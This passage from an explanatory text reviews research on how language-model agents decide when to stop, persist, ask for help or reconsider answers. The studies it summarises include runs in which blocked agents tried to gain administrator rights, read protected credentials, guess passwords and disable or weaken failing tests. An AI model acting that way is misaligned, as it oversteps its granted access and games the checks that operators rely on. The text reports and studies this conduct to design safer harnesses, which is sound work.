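Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent itself to choose how committed to be. Their agent treats thinking as one more possible action, with a benefit and a cost in time, and reconsiders only if that looks better than taking the next step. (The recursion in the section on optimal stopping compares reading and deciding in the same way.) In Tileworld they reduced this to a simple rule:

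carry on if distance to the current hole < average distance to a square / expected number of new holes

Suppose the average distance is ten steps and a new hole appears every ten steps. Five steps after it last reconsidered, the agent expects half a new hole, so it carries on if its target is less than 20 steps away. After 20 steps it expects two new holes and carries on only if the target is less than five steps away. The agent therefore tends to finish if it has nearly arrived and to look for something closer if it still has a long way to go.

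When planning took no time, this agent outscored both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning took longest, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered more often as planning time increased, whereas a penalty for switching plans should make an agent reconsider less often. Schut and Wooldridge attribute this to more holes appearing and disappearing during longer planning periods. Another reason is that their Tileworld rule has no term for planning time, although their general theory does. The agent also needed to know in advance how often holes appeared, and that rate stayed fixed throughout each run.

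### Carrying on after the evidence is in

Today's software agents are mostly language models. A program called the *harness* runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. At each step, the agent can search for information, run a test, ask a person, give its answer or give up. It can go wrong by stopping before it knows enough, continuing after it knows enough, or abandoning a correct answer. The evidence is most thorough for the second of these errors.

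In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight model configurations on 102 software repair tasks and introduced twelve kinds of fault into the working environment. Some faults cleared on a retry, some only prevented testing, and six were permanent unless someone outside the run fixed them. Each of the 19,371 runs was limited to 80 steps. The researchers used fixed rules to mark the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong.

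In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By the fifth step it had seen its edit refused, found that the system administrator's account owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. It went on to retry the edit, attempt to gain administrator rights, try to read protected credentials and disable the failing test, until it ran out of steps.

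Without a tool for requesting help, agents facing permanent barriers collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs used up the whole budget. The agents could stop honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified.

Persistence also led agents to guess passwords, look for credentials and weaken tests without authorisation. Unsafe requests like these occurred in 18% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs with permanent barriers and in about 3% to 4% of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence that it was blocked.

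The researchers decided what counted as sufficient evidence, so the agents might have seen it without understanding it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this possibility by asking agents to judge the evidence themselves. Seven agents used a search tool to answer questions that required two facts, with at most eight actions. In some runs the tool failed silently and returned only paragraphs about other subjects. After each result, the team copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question could not influence the original run.

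The agents labeled the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right, because its training had often given it enough information.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the judgments affected stopping by comparing runs at the same step. An agent that acts on its judgments should be more likely to answer if every result so far was useless than if an earlier result was useful and only the latest ones were not. All four models with downloadable weights were instead less likely to answer, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from agents that had found something useful and sensibly answered. But in a separate analysis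 of the three smallest models, each additional useless result also made them slightly less likely to answer.

The models' own estimates do not support the idea that they generally kept searching because they expected another search to help. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it had reported that answering immediately was more likely to succeed than continuing.

### Stopping too early

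An agent can also stop because it has found something plausible. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents real changes to open-source software and asked them to update the user documentation if needed. In 33% of the 1,267 submitted edits audited, the agent had missed decisive evidence and relied on assumptions instead. In 30%, the agent had changed the first relevant page it found and left other affected pages out of date.

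Some changes needed no new documentation, so the right response was to *abstain* (leave everything as it was). The next table shows three agents' errors on the private part of the benchmark.

| Agent | Needless edits (of 35 cases) | Missed updates (of 82 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 17 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 edited more readily than Claude Opus 4.8, making 20 more needless edits but missing 14 fewer updates. Its behaviour is therefore better only if a needless edit does less than 70% as much harm as a missed update. The best balance between these errors also depends on what share of a project's code changes need documentation.

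More reasoning can also make an agent stop too early. When Zhang and colleagues' search tool failed throughout a question, Qwen3-32B answered from memory 97% of the time with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. Answering from memory makes sense if the tool never recovers, but on questions where the tool started working after two failures, the model with reasoning on still answered before seeing any genuine result 47% of the time. It stopped earlier with reasoning on, but its decision to stop was no more sensitive to the evidence.

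A benchmark that records only successes can hide this. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), tests whether agents stop acting when they should, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its fixed search budget sets a deadline. An agent that always waits until the last step may then score as well as one that weighs the evidence. Changing the budget, or comparing different histories at the same step, can distinguish the two agents.

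### Abandoning a right answer

Reconsidering can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, work through 2,000 maths problems and sampled ten intermediate points in each solution. At each point, they compared the model's success if it answered at once with its success if it kept reasoning. Answering at once was better at enough points to build a training set from them.

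They then trained a model to recognise such points and tested it on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It solved more problems with less reasoning than the model without this training. This suggests the harmful points were more than chance variation in the measurements. But the results don't show how often the model had reached the right answer and then dropped it, because a model that reasons for too long can also use up its budget before answering. The experiment also doesn't show how the model would respond to a doubtful user, since nobody challenged its answers.

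A simple calculation shows when a second look is worthwhile. Suppose an agent's review corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If 60% of its first answers are right, a review raises that to 66%. If 80% are right, a review lowers it to 78%, because there are so many more right answers to spoil. Repeated reviews with the same error rates would bring either agent towards 75%. The break-even point is:

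share of answers right = correction rate / (correction rate + spoiling rate)

A strong agent therefore needs a more reliable review than a weak one. An agent that rereads its own solution may repeat the original mistake or make a new one, while running the code on a test case gives it evidence from outside the model. A reasonable rule, which amounts to hysteresis, is to keep the first answer unless the review finds a specific problem, such as a failed test or a wrong step.

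An agent needs similar care when a user challenges its answer. If the user asks "are you sure?" after every answer, the question has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's confidence. But if a user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection lowers a 90% probability of being right to 75%. The agent may then have good reason to check its answer, but little reason to switch to another. If the user repeats the objection without adding a reason, the agent should not count it again.

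### Giving the agent a way to ask for help

The simplest successful remedy for persistence was an "escalate to human" tool, which ended the run and filed a report. Chen and colleagues added it to half of their runs, with instructions to use it for problems the agent could not fix itself. On tasks with permanent barriers, the share of runs that used up the whole budget fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

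The effect varied widely between models. The table lists them by success rate on unblocked tasks, from 72% down to 43%.

| Model | Change in runs using the whole budget (percentage points) | Change in calls after sufficient evidence | Runs in which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | −6.8 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | −8.9 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −40.0 | −42.4 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −36.6 | −30.4 | 82% |
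| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −64.6 | −30.4 | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −73.3 | −45.0 | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −0.2 | −4.2 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.6 | −0.9 | 20% |

The two GPT-5.6 models and the two Qwen models rarely or never used up the budget even without the tool. The Qwen models usually submitted unverified work instead, and mostly still did with the tool.

Making it easier to stop also led to some needless requests for help. On tasks where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, ten runs ended with a request for help and no repair. Nine of these were GPT-5.6 Terra runs. That model's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. An agent should therefore retry a fault that may be temporary before asking for help.

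A request for help also takes a person's time, and more of it if the report is incomplete. Another language model rated 74% of the reports as sufficient for someone to act on immediately. Almost all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% left out part of what the agent had already changed or tested. Adding a fixed field for completed and untested work would be an easy improvement.

Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which seldom asked for help. When the record showed a pattern such as a refused edit, a file owned by an administrator and a refused change of permissions, the monitor reminded the agent to review what it could still do and gave it a partly completed report. The agent could still choose to continue. On 102 new tasks with permanent barriers, it asked for help in 43% of runs, up from 16%.

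In this test, a script removed the barrier as soon as the agent asked for help, letting it continue. The share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. In both versions, the agent succeeded in about half of the runs in which it asked for help, close to its success rate on unblocked tasks. It could evidently make many of these repairs once the barrier was gone, and the monitor did not noticeably reduce its success on unblocked tasks. Real help would take longer to arrive.

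### Enforcing the stop

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to get agents to stop using a failing search tool. Their original prompt did not mention the budget or that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so it was somewhat reasonable for the agents to persist.

Telling agents that they could answer from memory hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, but it made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. On 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before getting any genuine result. Showing the agents a running count of their own "useless" judgments did not cause them to stop. When the prompt explicitly told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed this rule, and the other two open models did not.

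Telling the models the budget and the penalty for not answering increased success, but the three smallest models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the budget doubled from 8 actions to 16, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many tool calls to a failing source but were not right more often.

Finally, the harness enforced the rule by removing every option except answering once the agent had judged five consecutive results useless. The table shows average success over six conditions, which included tools that worked, failed throughout, recovered or failed partway.

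| Model | Original prompt | Budget stated | Enforced stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Measured by success alone, telling the agent its budget often worked as well as enforcing the stop. It worked much better for Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to answer too early when it wasn't told the budget. With an enforced stop, the agent stops at the same point even when the budget doubles, so enforcement saves calls whenever the budget is large.

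The rule requires asking the model three to five extra questions per task to get its judgments. When a model's reasoning already includes these judgments, a keyword search can extract them instead. Labeling a result useless if it shared few words with the question took even less computation and worked about as well as the models' own judgments in this experiment.

Requiring five useless results in a row is the kind of run rule that did worse than a lead rule in the section on hysteresis. Restarting the count after a useful result makes more sense here, since the tool may have recovered. The rule still depends on the agent recognising nearly every failure. If the agent recognises 97% of useless results, with independent errors, it needs about 5.5 of them on average to count five in a row. At 76%, it needs about 12, which is more than the budget allowed.

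Recognition did fall as low as 76% for one model when Zhang and colleagues used pages on the right subject with the supporting facts removed. The enforced stop still increased success, but stating the budget worked better. Real search tools often fail in this less obvious way. They may also take longer to recover than the tools in the experiment, so a limit of five could make the agent leave shortly before a tool recovers.

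### Supplying probabilities and costs

Another approach is to give the model the numbers it needs to decide. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can choose a box at once or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B followed the paper's reference strategy in 94% of 100 puzzles when given the probability for each box, and in 23% when not. With reasoning off, it followed the strategy in only 20%, even when given the probabilities.

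Ding and colleagues describe the reference strategy as choosing a box once its probability exceeds γ. This is correct when two boxes remain but not always when there are three. Suppose all three are equally likely and γ is 0.4. Choosing at once gives an expected reward of 0.33, but the strategy is to check a box first, because 0.33 is below γ. Checking one box raises the chance of success to two thirds but lowers the expected reward to 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27. The 94% therefore measures how well the model followed the researchers' rule, which differs slightly from how often it made the best choice.

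In a more realistic test, the model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could look each one up at a cost. It should do so when:

γ × chance of being right after looking it up > chance of being right from memory

Looking everything up raised accuracy from 23% to 58%. With γ at 0.5, a lookup is worth 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29, so the agent should answer from memory if it has more than a 29% chance of being right. The model's stated confidence was useless for this calculation until the researchers recalibrated it on other questions, which reduced the average error from 62 percentage points to 3.

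The recalibrated probabilities made the model's choices follow the rule much more closely, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a third task, the model had to read data files and could either guess their format from the file name or run tests to establish it. Giving the model probabilities for the formats raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. The method adds little to the running cost, but someone has to collect past cases, fit the probabilities, and refit them if the work changes.

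### Training on pairs of cases

Ordinary training often teaches an agent a fixed habit. When Ding and colleagues trained their file-reading agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, it learned to always run a test before its first attempt, however large the penalty for testing. Adding the probabilities during training preserved its ability to adapt. Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, was no better at abandoning the failing tool in Zhang and colleagues' study. It used its whole search budget on 45% of questions and was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures.

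*CaRT* tries to prevent such habits by training a model on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, a simulated doctor has just asked the question that makes a correct diagnosis likely, so the right decision is to stop. In the other, a less useful question replaces it, and the right decision is to continue. Both conversations are the same length, so the model cannot learn to stop based on length, as it did with ordinary training on examples. The researchers also added written explanations of each decision.

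After this training, a model with three billion parameters stopped at better moments than an untrained version, and its diagnoses were more accurate than when it always asked a fixed number of questions equal to its average. The advantage was smaller for skin conditions, which the training had not covered. When tested on telling the two members of a pair apart, the untrained model was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training on pairs raised this to 85%. Adding the explanations improved the timing overall but lowered accuracy on this test to 66%, so the method still makes many mistakes on individual decisions.

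Its main drawback is the work needed to prepare the data. The researchers had to simulate conversations and measure the success of a diagnosis after each question. This is feasible when every case has a known answer, but harder for open-ended work such as planning a project.

### Do the results hold for frontier models?

Larger models also keep working when they should stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the better models at ordinary repairs, but once it had the tool for requesting help, it made 42 fewer calls after the evidence was sufficient, so it had been wasting at least that many. GPT-5.6 Sol never used up its budget but still made unsafe requests in 4% of runs without the tool. Knowing when to stop seems partly separate from skill at the task.

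There are signs of improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model in Zhang and colleagues' study whose stopping partly followed the evidence. The model was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the search tool had failed from the start than at the same step in runs where the tool had failed only recently. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but its average success rate over all six conditions rose by only two points, which could be chance with a sample of 100 questions.

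The evidence for fixes is less even across models. Chen and colleagues tested the help-request tool on large commercial models, where it mostly worked well. Enforced stopping helped both Claude models when the search tool failed. The training method in *CaRT* and the probabilities in *Calibrate-Then-Act* were tested only on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model may estimate its own chances better and gain less from either, but it may also make better use of the probabilities it is given, as Qwen3-8B did with its reasoning on. None of these experiments includes the strongest models now available, so a company should repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

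### Budgets, tests and actions that cannot be undone

Waiting usually removes fewer options for a software agent than for a self-driving car. A car 20 metres from a pedestrian loses its last chance to stop within about a second, while a coding agent blocked by file permissions has much the same options at step 80 as at step 10. The coding agent's limit is usually a *budget* of steps, time or money that someone has chosen and can extend. The harness can also pause the agent until a person replies. Some software faces real deadlines, such as an auction closing or a server running out of disk space, and the boundaries from the section on optimal stopping apply directly in those cases.

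Software agents also have more ways to learn without committing themselves. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) separates actions that improve the evidence for a decision from actions that advance the task. A coding agent can read a file without changing it, try a repair on a copy, and restore the earlier version if a test fails, whereas a car has to keep moving while it gathers more readings. For work of this kind, the coding agent should often try a repair early, because a test result is better evidence than more reasoning and a failed attempt does little harm.

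The rule for a stopped robotaxi also applies to deletions, payments and sent messages. If asking the user would settle the matter, the agent should act without asking only when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its harm is less than the burden of asking.

Suppose an agent is 98% sure that a folder of old backups is safe to delete, and that a wrong deletion would do 1,000 times as much harm as interrupting the user. It should ask first, because it would need to be more than 99.9% sure to delete the folder without asking. Making an action reversible is often easier than making the agent more certain. If the agent can move the folder to a recycle bin for 30 days instead, a mistake might do only five times as much harm as an interruption. It would then need to be only more than 80% sure, so it can move the folder without asking.

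Retrying also becomes risky when an action has lasting effects. An agent can repeat a search that times out, but if a payment times out, the money may already have gone, and a second attempt could pay the bill twice. The agent should first check whether the payment went through, or attach a reference number that lets the bank recognise and ignore a duplicate.

For the same reason, a limit on the number of steps is a weak safeguard for an agent with access to valuable systems. Gemini 3.5 Flash needed only a few of its 80 steps to look for protected credentials. The harness can refuse requests for such credentials whatever the agent believes about its task, and hold deletions and payments until a person approves them.
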